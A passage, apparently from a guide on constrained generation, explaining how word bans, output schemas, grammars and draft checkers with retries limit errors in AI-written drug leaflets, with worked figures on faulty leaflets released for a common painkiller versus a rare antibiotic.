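|---|---|---|
| Include a "Dose" section | The heading is present | Whether the text below it is correct |
| Use only doses from the approved document | The dose field contains a listed dose | Whether it is the right dose for this patient |
| Do not promise a cure | The word "cure" is absent | The same promise in other words |
| Make no unverified claim | Nothing about claims in free text | Whether they are true or have a source |

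A ban on words is weak because models can express the same meaning in other words. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews as positive or negative, but blocked those two words and allowed only alternatives such as "enjoyable" and "disappointing". Qwen3.5 4B still labelled 85.8% of the reviews correctly, compared with 94.6% without the ban. The researchers consider this promising for filtering prohibited content, but it also shows that a model can still convey a judgement without the blocked words.

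A badly designed schema can force a model to break a rule. If the schema requires a number for the dose and the approved document gives none, the mask blocks "not stated" and the model has to invent a dose. This violates the proof's assumption that the grammar permits the correct answer. Every field that might lack a verified value therefore needs to allow "not stated" as an entry.

Consistency over a long text is harder to enforce. The context-free grammars that most tools use cannot require two passages of arbitrary text to be identical. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one system that goes further, Synchromesh, which also enforces rules about the scope and type of names in program code. For a leaflet, the simplest solution is to have software insert the same approved dose wherever it is needed, so that the model never writes it.

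### Checking the finished draft and retrying

A check on the finished draft can test for properties that no grammar can enforce, such as whether the doses on different pages agree and whether the approved document supports each claim. If the draft fails, the software can request a correction or generate a new draft. Unlike filtering demonstrations, which changes only what the model learns, this check applies to the text the patient will receive.

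With a perfect checker, no faulty draft gets through. Retrying then works like rejection sampling, so it avoids the distortion that masking causes. Retrying is practical when most drafts pass. If 92% of leaflet drafts pass, the hospital needs to generate about 1.09 drafts for each one it releases.

When a checker is imperfect, the share of accepted drafts that are faulty depends on how often the model makes mistakes. Suppose a checker catches 90% of faulty drug leaflets and never rejects a good one. Suppose also that 2% of the model's drafts are faulty for a common painkiller, and 90% are faulty for a rare antibiotic that the model has learned little about. About 0.2% of the accepted painkiller leaflets will then be faulty, compared with about 47% of the accepted antibiotic leaflets.

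| Medicine | Faulty drafts | Drafts rejected | Faulty leaflets released after unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common painkiller | 2% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Rare antibiotic | 90% | 81% | 47% |

For the antibiotic, only 10% of drafts are good, and another 9% are faulty but pass the check. The system retries until a draft passes, so nearly half of the released leaflets are faulty.

A rejected draft is therefore evidence that the model may lack information about the subject. If the hospital sends a case to a pharmacist after the first rejection, only 9% of antibiotic requests result in a faulty leaflet from the model. The pharmacist handles 81% of antibiotic requests but fewer than 2% of painkiller requests.
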